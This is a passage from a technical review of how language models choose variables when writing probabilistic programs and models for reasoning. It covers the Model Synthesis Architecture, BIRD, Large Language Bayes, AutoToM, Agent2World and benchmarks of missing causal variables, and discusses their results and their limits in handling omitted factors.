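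    if athlete pulled a muscle in an earlier match:
        s = s * 0.7
    return s * effort(athlete, match) / 100
```

The 0.05 and the 0.7 also come from the language model. In the description, the injury is rare and makes an athlete pull less hard, but there is no number for either.

This code applies to every athlete in every match. By the third match, each has about a 10% chance of having pulled a muscle in one of the first two. If Avery loses unexpectedly, the program can partly attribute the loss to an unreported injury. Without the remark about Kay, the program would probably have had no variable for injuries, and could have explained Avery's loss only by weakness, low effort or strong opponents. The remark about Kay changes which explanations the model allows for the other athletes' losses, even though it doesn't change their actual risk of injury.

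The only check on the finished program is whether it compiles and returns an answer. This catches missing definitions and syntax errors, but it cannot catch a variable that has no effect. Suppose the parser has written `condition(had_old_oar(elaine))`, and the program defines `had_old_oar` as a coin flip that nothing else depends on. The program will pass this check. It will keep only the runs in which Elaine had an old oar, but she will be no more likely to be strong in those runs than in the discarded ones, so the answer will be the same as if the program had no variable for the oar.

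A program that runs can also distort the meaning of the prose it was written from. For one canoe race, a participant wrote that Quinn was a newcomer with far fewer hours on the water than anyone else. According to the retrieved description, an inexperienced racer puts in less effort and is "probably less strong". The code excerpt defines an inexperienced racer as one whose effort and strength are both below set thresholds. If the program conditions on Quinn being inexperienced, it discards every run in which he is strong, which makes a probable weakness certain. Even if Quinn won every race that day, the program would still assign zero probability to his being strong. The participant's remark was about lack of practice, but the excerpt has no variable for skill and uses strength and effort instead.

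Finally, the system runs the program by rejection sampling, which works for any program the language model might write. Kay's injury has a probability of 0.05, so only one attempt in 20 satisfies that condition, and the attempt must also reproduce the match results. Wong and colleagues used 1,000 samples per program in their first two experiments, but only 500 in the third, where remarks like the one about Kay's injury made sampling slower. Each unusual factor therefore increases the computation needed to get an answer, but the system doesn't take this into account when it selects variables.

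### The Model Olympics

Wong and colleagues tested the system on their "Model Olympics", a set of short vignettes about tug-of-war, canoe racing and the biathlon. In each sport, an athlete's strength stays constant, while their effort (or, in the biathlon, shooting accuracy) varies from match to match.

In one tug-of-war vignette, Peyton competes three times, with a different partner each time, and always loses. The same four athletes compete in every match, two against two, so each of the others wins twice, and Peyton is probably weak. Participants answered eight questions about each vignette. Three were about the strength of particular athletes, three about their effort or accuracy in a particular match, and two about who would win a new match and by how much. Participants answered each question with five clicks on a scale, which they could spread out if they were unsure or put in two clusters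 if they saw two possibilities.

The researchers built the vignettes from 16 patterns of results. Twelve came from earlier research on tug-of-war, and the other four added surprising outcomes, such as a single loss by someone who otherwise wins. Tug-of-war problems like these are widely published, so the language model may have seen them in training. The canoe races were new but have almost the same causal structure.

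The three experiments differ mainly in how much the text explains:

| Experiment | Participants | Vignettes | What the text explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 18, from three sports | The variables, how they are distributed and how they combine |
| 2 | 80 | 18, with the same patterns of results | The names of the main variables |
| 3 | 20, plus 20 who wrote remarks | 9, from two sports | As in experiment 2, with one new remark per vignette |

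The figure of 78 comes from the paper's main text, while the supplement gives 76. In the first two experiments, each person judged two vignettes from each sport. In the third, everyone judged all nine.

Every stage used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model Meta released in 2024. For each vignette, the researchers ran the whole procedure ten times and treated each resulting program as one simulated participant. They compared the results with two baselines that used the same language model without a program. In one, the model answered the questions directly. In the other, it first reasoned in words, which is known as chain of thought. In the first two experiments, the researchers also compared the results with a program they had written by hand for each sport.

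### How well the system matched people

The researchers measured agreement in two ways. $R^2$ is the squared correlation between people's average answers and the system's. The Wasserstein distance compares the full distributions of answers, measuring the average distance that answers in one would have to move to match the other. For example, if half of the people answer 20 and half answer 80, while the system always answers 50, the averages are identical but the Wasserstein distance is 30 points.

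People disagree with each other, so no system can be expected to match them perfectly. The researchers therefore split the participants into random halves many times and measured how well the halves agreed. In all three experiments, the system's average answers correlated well with people's, and the correlations were generally within the range found between the halves. Its distributions were also about as close to people's as the two halves' distributions were to each other. Wong and colleagues warn that the human data were noisy and that these ranges were wide, which makes the standard easier to meet.

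The language model alone did worse in most comparisons, and the two baselines' judgments were often closer to each other than to people's. A tentative look at the errors suggested that the baselines gave too much weight to surprising results. In one canoe vignette, athlete A usually beat teams that included C, but lost once. People judged C to be rather weak, while both baselines rated C as particularly strong and predicted that C's team would win the next race against A's. A program with a variable for effort can attribute the loss to low effort by A in that race and weigh it against the other results.

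This is an advantage of computing all the answers from one joint distribution, but it is little evidence of whether the right variables were in the model. Some of the system's advantage over the baselines may also have come from its prompts, and the experiments don't show how much. When the system worked on one sport, its prompts included complete worked examples for the other two, from the description to the finished program. They also included examples about synchronised diving and, in the first two experiments, an exam. The baselines received the vignette and the instructions that human participants saw.

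The gap between the system and the baselines was larger for canoe racing than for tug-of-war. Wong and colleagues suggest that the language model struggled on its own because the canoe races were unfamiliar. But the system also had an example of tug-of-war, which has nearly the same structure of strength and effort. For the biathlon, whose structure differs more from the examples, the system and the baselines matched people about equally well. The researchers suspect this was because participants didn't know the sport. The results would also fit the explanation that the system gains most when it can adapt a program a person has already written.

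### An open world with one announced surprise

The largest gap appeared in the third experiment, which Wong and colleagues designed to test reasoning in an open world. They asked 20 people to act as sports commentators and add a detail that would make a particular result more or less likely. Some wrote about energy drinks, others about injuries, poor sleep or a stomach virus. A separate group then judged the vignettes with these details.

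The researchers had no hand-written program for this experiment because the existing ones could not represent the remarks. Given a remark about a stomach virus, the Model Synthesis Architecture writes a new program with a variable for the virus and a guess at how it affects an athlete. Its ability to do this for remarks that its designers did not choose is an advance over earlier probabilistic models of human reasoning.

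However, this experiment tests only part of open-world reasoning. The remark mentions the new factor, so neither the system nor the participants have to think of it. They still have to work out what it affects and by how much, which may require an intermediate variable such as technique. The text in the first two experiments also includes the main causes. None of the three experiments tests whether the system would consider a stomach virus if nobody had mentioned one.

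The researchers narrowed the test further by keeping only nine of the 81 remarks the commentators produced. They excluded remarks that hadn't changed the writer's own prediction in the requested direction, remarks longer than one sentence, and answers that looked like spam or the work of a language model. From the rest, they chose remarks about a single athlete and left out general conditions such as rain. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but general conditions are harder to model in one respect, because rain may affect everyone, and to different degrees, while an energy drink affects one person's strength.

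### Failures in the generated programs

Wong and colleagues inspected the programs as well as the answers and found several kinds of failure. Sometimes a program did not follow its own description. In canoe racing, the description might make the winner depend on the average speed of a team's rowers, while the code computes something else. This may do little harm. If the code adds the speeds instead, two teams of equal size will still finish in the same order, though by a different margin.

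Injuries were harder to model. A pulled shoulder should weaken an athlete in later matches but not earlier ones, and a remark that Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4 depends entirely on this order. The programs often got the order wrong until the researchers supplied functions for "before", "after" and "during", and an example of their use. The programs then handled such remarks, so the language model could use the idea of a sequence of events but did not reliably construct it on its own. The code for Kay's shoulder, shown above in simplified form, uses one of these functions. The good results of the third experiment were therefore obtained with a fix that the researchers added after seeing these errors.

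This was part of a wider dependence on the examples. The system could often rearrange elements of the example programs to suit a new sport, but it had difficulty inventing new ones when the sport required them. This seriously limits its use in everyday situations, where there may be no suitable example. The builders used four examples about sport and one about an exam, and they had a good idea of what the next problem would look like. A system that must answer questions about a leaking roof or a missed train would need a much broader collection of examples, or a language model that can work without one.

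The generated programs were also too similar to each other. Experiments 1 and 2 used the same patterns of results, but in experiment 2 the text left out how strength and effort work. If the system had filled this gap in various ways, its answers should have changed. They hardly did, as the $R^2$ between its average answers in the two experiments shows:

| Question | Tug-of-war | Canoe racing | Biathlon |
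|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Effort or accuracy in one match | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Result of a new match | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

People's answers in the two experiments were also highly correlated, but less than the system's, and the correlation was lowest for canoe racing. When left to themselves, people seem to have thought of other ways strength and effort could affect a canoe race. The system apparently produced much the same account that the researchers had written in experiment 1, and its worked examples were similar to that account. Wong and colleagues interpret this as a lack of variety in the models. The figures are averages over ten programs, so some differences between individual programs may have cancelled out.

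For a single question, by contrast, the system's answers were spread more smoothly and were less certain than people's, whose clicks clustered around a few values. The language model alone also gave clustered answers, but more often around the wrong values. Its clusters may be partly due to asking it for only five answers at a time.

Wong and colleagues suggest using more programs, or basing them on what participants report thinking about. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) takes a weighted average over many generated models. More programs will help with omissions only if some of them contain the missing factor.

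### Newer language models

Llama-3.1-70B is now far behind the leading models, which may avoid some of these failures. Wong and colleagues expected that larger models, or models trained specifically to write such programs, would depend less on the examples. They also wanted to repeat the comparison with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such a model would probably write better programs, but it would also do better without a program, and they did not predict which effect would be larger. The architecture's advantage over a language model alone could therefore grow or shrink.

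In the abstract of a later version for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Wong and colleagues add ablations (tests with parts of the system removed). They report that the full system captured people's judgements in all the experiments and did better than its base language model alone. This supports the design as a whole, but the comparison is again with the system's own language model.

In his 2026 essay, Tenenbaum predicts that within two years researchers will be able to write, in a day or less, the kind of Bayesian model that used to take them weeks. He describes the results for the Model Synthesis Architecture as preliminary and considers it an open question whether, and in what sense, the brain works this way.

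### Agreement with people as the yardstick

Agreement with people is a suitable measure for a study of how people think, but it rewards a system for sharing their oversights. Suppose that one lane of the canoe course is sheltered from the wind, and that Alice won her race in that lane. Most readers of the vignette will not think about lanes and will conclude that Alice is strong. A program without a variable for lanes will produce the same conclusion and score better than one that allows for a sheltered lane, although the second program's less certain estimate of her strength may be closer to the truth. Comparison with the hand-written programs would not expose the problem either, since they contain only the variables that the researchers considered important.

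The third experiment has the same limitation. Its new factors came from people who had just been asked what would change their minds, and the researchers kept a remark only if it had changed the writer's prediction. At least one person had therefore already recognised each of the nine factors as relevant. A factor that people habitually overlook had little chance of being included.

Wong and colleagues propose also judging future versions of the architecture by accuracy, meaning how good the generated models are. This would require situations with known outcomes. The Model Olympics has none, because the researchers generated its tournaments from templates and gave the athletes random names.

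## Other procedures for choosing variables and adding them later

The Model Synthesis Architecture keeps one of eight drafts of its background notes, and a factor missing from that draft is unlikely to get into the program later. Other systems fix a list of variables at the start, average over hundreds of models, or begin with a small model and add to it. For each, we can ask who proposes the variables, what makes the system stop, and what happens to a factor that nobody proposed. Of the systems below, only Large Language Bayes writes complete probabilistic programs like the boat-race model. The others build simpler probability models or models for planning, so their results are only indirect evidence about such programs.

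### Lists fixed at the start

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates which of two outcomes is more likely, for instance building a charging station at a certain site or not building one. The system separates the general scenario (choosing sites for charging stations) from the particular condition (this site is on a busy highway), and a language model proposes the factors from the scenario alone. The researchers wanted a neutral list, because the details of one site might lead the model to a stereotype, such as that charging stations belong in wealthy neighbourhoods.

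In BIRD, the language model writes ten sentences for each outcome, describing situations that would make it more likely, and then summarises these sentences as factors with possible values. It also judges which outcome each value supports. BIRD drops a factor if none of its values favours either outcome, such as the colour of the vehicle, and adds no factors after that.

If $f_1, \dots, f_N$ are the values of the factors and $O$ is one of the outcomes, BIRD combines them as follows:

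$$P(O \mid f_1, \dots, f_N) \approx \frac{\prod_j P(O \mid f_j)}{\prod_j P(O \mid f_j) + \prod_j \bigl(1 - P(O \mid f_j)\bigr)}$$

To find the individual probabilities, BIRD picks 128 random combinations of values and asks the language model to rate how likely the outcome is for each, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It then adjusts the probabilities until the formula roughly reproduces the ratings. For a particular site, the language model decides which values the description implies. If the description doesn't mention a factor, BIRD treats all its values as equally likely.

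Leaving factors off the list can make BIRD's answer more confident. Suppose a busy highway alone gives a probability of 0.75 for building. The only other factor on the list is the local power grid, which alone gives 0.75 if it has spare capacity and 0.25 if not. (BIRD starts from these values before adjusting them.) The description doesn't mention the grid, so BIRD averages the formula's results for the two cases, 0.90 with spare capacity and 0.50 without, and answers 0.70. If the language model had never listed the grid, the answer would have been 0.75. If it had listed the grid and another unmentioned factor of the same kind, the answer would have been 0.68.

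Feng and colleagues explicitly assume that the list is complete, meaning that the outcome depends on nothing else. This is the conjecture McCarthy wanted reasoners to write down, and BIRD can sometimes detect that it is false. When a condition matches none of the listed factors, the system returns "unknown", and the researchers suggest using the language model's ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead. But BIRD returns "unknown" only if somebody mentions the missing factor and the condition matches nothing else on the list. For example, if a site is on a busy highway and floods every spring, and the list includes traffic but not flooding, BIRD will match the highway to traffic and give an answer unaffected by the flooding.

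*Let's Think Var-by-Var* (Xia, Lu and Eisner, 2024) uses a similar list to answer questions such as how much an Airbnb with at least two beds costs in Newark. The language model proposes variables (here price, rating, beds and location) and chooses pairs that affect each other. The prompt allows at most four variables, and no more pairs than variables, because the system computes an exact sum of probabilities over every combination of the variables' values. These limits apply however much information is lost, unlike Icard and Goodman's criterion.

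The language model then estimates probabilities for each variable and each pair, such as the distribution of prices for each number of beds. These estimates may contradict each other, so the system looks for the joint distribution $p$ that minimises

$$-H(p) + \sum_i w_i \,(b_i - p_i)^2$$

Here $b_i$ is one of the language model's estimates, $p_i$ is the corresponding probability under $p$, and $w_i$ is a weight. $H(p)$ is the entropy, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. The resulting distribution fits the estimates as well as possible and is otherwise as spread out as possible.

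An omitted factor can still have some influence here. If the language model's estimate for two-bed listings is good, it already averages over seasons and neighbourhoods, whether or not the probabilistic model has variables for them. The system also prompts the language model to answer the original question directly, and that answer may reflect other information it has. However, the system can lose a fact stated in the question, because it discards every variable with no direct or indirect link to the variable being estimated. If the language model lists location but doesn't pair it with another variable, the system will ignore Newark and estimate the price of two-bed listings in general.

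### Averaging over many models

A language model that leaves a factor out of one program may include it in the next. Domke uses this in Large Language Bayes, where the language model writes many programs for the same problem and the data determine how much each one counts. The user supplies a description $t$ in plain language, some data $x$, and a quantity $z$ to predict. The language model writes programs $m^{(1)}, \dots, m^{(N)}$, an inference algorithm runs each of them, and the final answer is a weighted average:

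$$p(z \mid x, t) \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} w^{(n)}\, p(z \mid x, m^{(n)}), \qquad w^{(n)} = \frac{p(x \mid m^{(n)})}{\sum_{n'=1}^{N} p(x \mid m^{(n')})}$$

$p(x \mid m^{(n)})$ is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the program gives to the data before being conditioned on them. In theory, a program's weight should also depend on how likely the language model was to write it. The formula leaves this factor out because likelier programs already turn up more often in the sample, so including it would count it twice.

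The method worked well in one of Domke's tests, where it was enough for one program to include the right dependency. A user has recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days and wants a prediction for the next. It rained on eight of them, including the last three. Many programs treated the days as independent and gave rain a probability of about 0.36. Others allowed for neighbouring days tending to be alike, and gave about 0.67. A plain average over all the programs was 0.57, but the weighted average was 0.79, because one program that allowed for longer spells of weather fitted the data much better and dominated the result.

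Weighting the programs can't make up for a factor that none of them includes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three programs give the data probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so their weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. A fourth program, with a variable the others lack, would have given the data a probability of 0.16 and received a weight of 0.80. If the language model never writes this program, the other three weights still add up to one. The weights only compare the programs with each other, so they don't measure whether the best one fits the data well. That requires a separate test, such as a predictive check.

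Sampling more programs helps only if the missing factor turns up often enough. Domke used 1,024 programs for most of the tests. If one program in 1,000 includes the factor, there is a 36% chance that none of the 1,024 will, and if one in 10,000 does, the chance is 90%. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, the number of programs needed grows with the mismatch between what the language model tends to write and what the data support, so the method won't work well if the language model is extremely unlikely to write a program that fits the data. Many programs also fail to run. In a problem about the density of gold along a rod, only 192 of 16,384 programs worked with the smaller of two datasets.

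Weighting also requires data to which the programs assign different probabilities. In the boat race, any program that treats Alice and Ben alike gives Alice a 0.5 probability of winning the first race, whether or not it has a variable for old oars. All such programs therefore have equal weight after one race. Many everyday questions come with only a few observations, so the weighted average may be close to an unweighted one.

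Domke and three colleagues later examined this weakness in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the weighting has a "closed-world interpretation", in which one of the sampled programs is expected to be adequate. For each of three hazards (hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires), they had a language model write 250 programs to predict the losses of American counties. In each case, a single program received at least 99.8% of the weight. The average was in effect a choice of one model, although there was no reason to think that this model was right.

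Bhide and colleagues then tried stacking, which chooses the program weights that best predict each observation from the others. This spread the weight over two or three programs, but the predictions for ten new counties hardly changed. For hurricanes, the score was −5.999 with stacking and −5.983 without (higher is better). Stacking better reflects uncertainty about which program is best, but it uses the same programs, and they acknowledge that the result still depends on the programs' quality and diversity.

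A program's weight can even depend on how the language model writes it. Computing the marginal likelihood exactly is usually too hard, so Large Language Bayes uses a lower bound, which is closer to the true value for some ways of writing a model than for others. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, wrote a standard statistical model of eight schools in two mathematically equivalent ways. Under Domke's procedure, one version received 1.9 times the weight of the other. In a similar problem with 64 groups, the ratio was 8.9. A program with the right variables could therefore receive less weight than a worse one because of its coding style. Taking more samples may not even this out, because language models can favour one style. In 360 programs from six language models, the share written in one of the two styles ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the language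 model.

### Starting small and adding variables

The systems so far never revise their variables in response to the answer. AutoToM does. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built AutoToM to infer what people believe or want from their behaviour, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. A language model proposes a minimal model of the last moment in a story, and the system computes an answer. It then scores the model $M$ for the question $q$:

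$$U(M, q) = -H\bigl(P(q \mid X)\bigr) - \alpha\,|M|$$

Here $X$ stands for the observed facts, $H$ is the entropy of the answer, $|M|$ is the number of mental variables and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each. A model scores well if it is small and its answer is nearly certain. If the score is below a threshold, the system tries adding variables from a fixed list: a goal, a belief, an observation, or what another person believes and wants. It keeps the one that raises the score most. When no variable helps, it adds an earlier moment of the story. It stops when the score reaches the threshold or nothing improves it.

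In one test story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey then damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes that they are fresh. The initial model contains the state of the roses, her observation and her belief, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Its score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM adds her action and her goal. The model can then use the fact that she is arranging the roses for a customer, which she would be unlikely to do if she thought they were damaged.

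The threshold is low. With two possible answers and as many mental variables as Kavya's first model, AutoToM would stop once one answer reached a probability of about 65%.

A more serious problem is that AutoToM expands a model when its answer is uncertain, but leaving out a variable can make the answer more certain. The small model of Mary's gloves gave a probability of 0.955 that she had her bicycle, compared with 0.673 in the full model. Before costs, AutoToM's formula would score the small model at −0.18 and the full one at −0.63. A system using this formula would not look for other explanations of the gloves, and if somebody suggested the lost pair, it would reject the variable for making the answer less certain. Icard and Goodman's criterion can favour the larger model in this case, but it requires a full model for comparison, which AutoToM doesn't have.

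AutoToM also isn't guaranteed to find the best model its menu allows. It adds one variable at a time, so it can miss two variables that help only in combination. It computes the entropy from probabilities supplied by the language model, so a bad estimate can stop the search too early. It can't add a factor outside the menu, such as Kavya's poor eyesight, as a separate variable.

A robot can instead expand its model when it has no way to reach its goal. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to serve a heated chicken burger. Its initial model contains the rooms, the furniture and some basic actions, but no burger. The system translates the instruction into a logical goal and checks which objects and properties in the goal are missing from the model. A language model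 then proposes hypotheses to fill the gaps, for instance that there is a burger in the fridge and that it is a chicken burger.

Each hypothesis comes with a condition for checking it, such as standing in front of the open fridge. Until the robot checks it, the planner treats the hypothesis as neither true nor false and heavily penalizes acting on it, so the robot usually checks first. If the hypothesis is false, the language model proposes another one, taking the failure into account. In a demonstration with a microwave, the robot assumed that each press of a button would add 10 seconds. It pressed the button, saw the time go up by 5 seconds, corrected its model and set the microwave to the required 40 seconds. A model generated to answer a single question gets no such correction from observation.

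The search ends when the robot finishes the task or uses up a fixed number of attempts. Xiao and colleagues list several assumptions on which success depends. The robot's basic skills must work reliably, and the task must be possible. The goal must be expressible in logic and verifiable with the robot's sensors. The instruction must name the missing concepts, and the language model must find a correct hypothesis within a limited number of attempts.

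If all of these assumptions hold, it is not surprising that the robot reaches its goal. But the last two assume away most of what makes the frame problem hard. The robot searches for a chicken burger because the instruction mentions one. If the only clean plate will crack in the microwave and nobody has said so, no unfamiliar term in the goal will trigger a hypothesis about plates. The plan will look complete, and the robot may discover the problem only when the plate breaks.

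### Searching the web before writing the model

A language model can look up missing factors instead of relying on its own memory. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) begins with a "Deep Researcher", a language model agent that searches the web for details missing from a description. It takes at most ten steps, then writes a more complete specification. Another agent turns the specification into a model, and two more test the model and send it back for repairs. The results are planning models and simulators, which describe what each action requires and what it changes, usually without probabilities.

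Web search can supply factors that neither the user nor the language model thought of. The agent still has to choose its search terms, but these can be general. An agent that looks up what decides a rowing race may find a page about wind and sheltered lanes without having thought of either. It won't find out that a rower borrowed an old oar this morning. At best, it will learn that equipment matters and include a variable for it. Everyday situations often depend on such local facts, so web search probably helps more with general causes than with the details of a particular case.

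### How accurate the answers are

Most tests of these systems measure their answers. Feng and colleagues gave BIRD 350 pairs of conditions in which both conditions supported the same outcome, and compared its probabilities with people's judgements of which condition, if either, supported the outcome more strongly. BIRD scored 0.59 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false and missed classifications. GPT-4, estimating each probability after reasoning step by step, scored 0.29, below the 0.33 expected from random guessing. When GPT-4 was given both conditions at once and only had to compare them, it scored 0.54. Its main difficulty therefore seems to have been rating separate cases on a consistent scale, which a fixed list of factors helps with.

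In a second test, BIRD chose between two outcomes on three sets of questions about common sense, planning and the order of events. With Llama-3.1-70B, it was 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than step-by-step reasoning by the same model. With the older Llama-2, it was 2.4 points better on one set but 2.8 and 4.8 points worse on the others. In both tests, the researchers left out every condition that matched none of BIRD's factors. This makes the comparison of probabilities fair, but it removes the cases in which the list of factors was most obviously incomplete.

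Xia and colleagues had a better standard for judging omissions because they compared their answers with real data: Airbnb listings, an American survey of how people spend their time, and the World Values Survey. A factor that affects prices will affect the listings even if everyone overlooks it. On average, their models came about as close to the real distributions as the language model did when asked directly, so writing down the variables made the reasoning open to inspection but did not make the answers more accurate.

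Domke invented new problems so that the language model couldn't have memorised the solutions, and mainly compared the weighted average with a plain one. Weighting clearly helped in the problem about gold when there were 150 measurements. Weighting was not obviously better for estimating a politician's popularity from polls or for predicting the temperature in various cities.

AutoToM's accuracy was, on average, 17.5 percentage points higher than that of its language model alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five sets of theory-of-mind questions. All the results use GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. For the last column, the researchers specified the probabilistic models by hand and AutoToM carried out the remaining steps.

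| Question set | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM | AutoToM with hand-specified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 88.3 | 88.8 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 75.5 | 79.8 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 81.4 | 84.0 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Average | 63.4 | 80.9 | 82.7 |

Xiao and colleagues judged the robot by whether it completed the task. They used a simulated world of blocks, eight household tasks in each of five simulated houses, and five tasks in a real home, with three trials of each household task. In simulation, planners consistently failed if they could not expand their models. Planners that could expand them did better when they treated the new hypotheses as uncertain than when they treated them as facts, and so did the real robot. Completing a task is good evidence that the model contained enough for that task, although the instructions had named the missing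 objects and properties.

### Whether the right variables are there

A correct answer doesn't show that a model has the right variables, since errors can cancel out and an omitted factor may happen not to matter. The last column of the table above gives more direct evidence, because the comparison changes who specifies the model but keeps the inference method the same. On average, AutoToM scores less than two points lower with its own models than with the researchers' models, and it scores slightly higher on BigToM. The menu makes specifying a model easier, because it contains the variables that cognitive scientists already use for questions of this kind. Zhang and colleagues report that, even with this menu, the system sometimes fails to recognise that a mental variable is relevant and ends up with an insufficient model.

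In BIRD, asking for example situations and then summarising them into factors, instead of asking for a list of factors outright, raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points with Llama-2 and 3.9 with Llama-3.1. The rest of the method was the same, so the plain lists probably lacked factors that mattered. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests a simple way to get better variables from a language model.

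BIRD also generates follow-up questions by picking the most important listed factor that a description doesn't mention. In 250 comparisons, people preferred BIRD's question 52.8% of the time, preferred one the language model wrote directly 32.8% of the time, and otherwise found the two equally useful. So the list often contains something worth asking about. This test can't show what the list is missing, because BIRD's questions only cover listed factors.

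Hu and colleagues examined the contents of the models directly. Their test has 103 planning domains, each with a description in words and a reference model. It measures how well the generated model matches the reference in its predicates (the properties and relations it can represent) and in the parameters, preconditions and effects of its actions. An F1 score, here in percent, falls both when an element is missing and when there is one too many. These are the results with GPT-4.1-mini:

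| Method | Models that run (%) | F1 for preconditions | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 45.5 | 33.9 | 38.5 |
| Earlier method with up to three corrections | 78.2 | 49.3 | 60.1 |
| Agent2World with a single agent | 79.2 | 60.1 | 69.6 |
| Full Agent2World | 93.1 | 63.7 | 75.4 |

Preconditions, the conditions that must hold before an action can work, were the hardest part for every method in the table. The full system scored 87.2 for predicates but 63.7 for preconditions. The precondition score is a measure of the qualification problem, although it doesn't separate missing conditions from superfluous ones.

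Much of the rise in average F1 from 38.5 to 75.4 may come from getting more models to run, rather than from making the models more complete. Models that don't run appear to score zero. With a smaller language model, one method produced no working models and scored zero for every component, although its text was 75% similar to the references. If we assume this and divide each average by the share of models that run, the working models score about 85 for the single attempt and 81 for the full system. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the single attempt probably succeeds on the easier domains. The table also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the web search and how much from the testing and repairs.

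Each reference contains only what its writer put in. If the writer left out a condition that matters in reality, a generated model that includes it will lose points.

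## What language models leave out and wrongly include

A language model that chooses the variables for a program can leave out a factor that matters or include one that does not. An extra variable is often harmless. For example, the colour of a rower's shirt changes nothing if no other variable depends on it. But an unneeded cause can distort an answer as much as a missing one. If Mary never loses her gloves, a program that gives her a 50% chance of having lost them will greatly underestimate the probability that she has her bicycle.

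Researchers have tested language models for both mistakes, but none of the tests below involves writing a probabilistic program. Most of them used language models from 2023 to early 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models explain observations, distinguishes proposing explanations from choosing among candidates. A language model writing a program has to propose the factors itself, while several of the tests only require it to choose from a list.

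### Missing variables in causal graphs

Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2024) ran the most direct test of how well language models propose missing variables, in *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs*. They deleted each variable in turn from seven existing causal graphs (diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects) and asked language models what was missing.

The researchers first used multiple-choice questions to test whether models could fill a gap in a graph. When the wrong options were unrelated to the subject, such as "book sales" and "movie ratings", GPT-4 made no mistakes on most of the graphs. A model can pass this test just by recognising the subject, so the researchers then deleted two variables and offered both as options, only one of which fitted the gap in question. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still did well, while smaller models had more trouble with the larger graphs.

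In the open version there were no options. The language model made five suggestions for each missing variable, and only the closest one counted. Sheth and colleagues scored it in two ways. One was the similarity in meaning between the suggestion and the deleted variable, as measured by a separate text-comparison model. The other was a rating by GPT-4, which also saw the rest of the graph. These are GPT-4's results, on scales where 1 is the best score:

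| Graph | Variables | Similarity | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 5 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Choice of transport | 6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Breathlessness | 8 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 9 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Childhood lung illness | 20 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Car insurance | 27 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Patient monitoring | 37 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The similarity score is too strict. It gave "shortness of breath" only 0.57 as a match for "dyspnea", the medical term for it, while GPT-4 rated the match 9.5 out of 10. GPT-4's ratings make more sense, but in this table it was rating its own suggestions. The average ratings of the other models ranged from 0.55 for a small Llama 2 model to 0.71 for GPT-3.5.

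On average, the models did better with variables in the middle of a graph, such as an intermediate step between a cause and its effect, than with final effects or with causes that have no causes of their own in the graph. Mary's lost gloves are a cause of this last kind, and so are many of the alternative explanations that matter in reasoning from an effect back to its cause. The models were therefore weaker where an omission tends to do the most damage. This may be partly because these variables offer fewer clues, since scores rose with the number of arrows connecting a variable to the rest of the graph.

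Results for common causes, which affect two other variables, were mixed. GPT-4's suggestions received average ratings of 0.95 on a protein network, 0.73 on patient monitoring and 0.78 on car insurance. One of the smaller models received only 0.10 on the protein network.

Some of these scores may come from memory, because most of the graphs had been in print for decades. Sheth and colleagues reply that no model reproduced a graph word for word, and that the Alzheimer's graph appeared after the models' announced training cut-off. GPT-4 did very well on that graph. A language model writing a program may use any general knowledge it has, including knowledge of Alzheimer's disease, so memory is a problem only if the model has memorized which variables a particular graph contains.

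The task is easier than choosing variables for a program, both because the prompt states that something is missing and because the rest of the graph is already correct. The scoring also allows full marks for one good suggestion and four irrelevant ones, so the test measures what models leave out but not what they wrongly include.

### Asking for the missing fact

Sometimes a model includes the right variable but its value is unknown. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether language models can tell which value to ask for. In its simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The language model should ask how many she had at first.

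Each problem consists of variables, constraints $C$ that connect them, a set $A$ of known values, and a target $y$. A set of variables $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient if learning their values would settle the target:

$$C \wedge A \wedge \mathrm{Known}(\mathcal{X}) \implies \mathrm{Known}(y)$$

Li and colleagues mostly used problems in which one more value is enough, and had the language model pick it from a list. The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person (for instance, that she is stubborn if she is jittery and strange) and ask whether she has some other property. The planning problems ask for the shortest way to rearrange some blocks when part of the starting position is unknown. The arithmetic problems are at school level, written either in words or as equations. The table gives the percentage of correct choices without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step:

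| Method | Logic | Planning | Arithmetic in equations | Arithmetic in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 98.0 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 96.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 94.7 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 96.7 | 86.8 |
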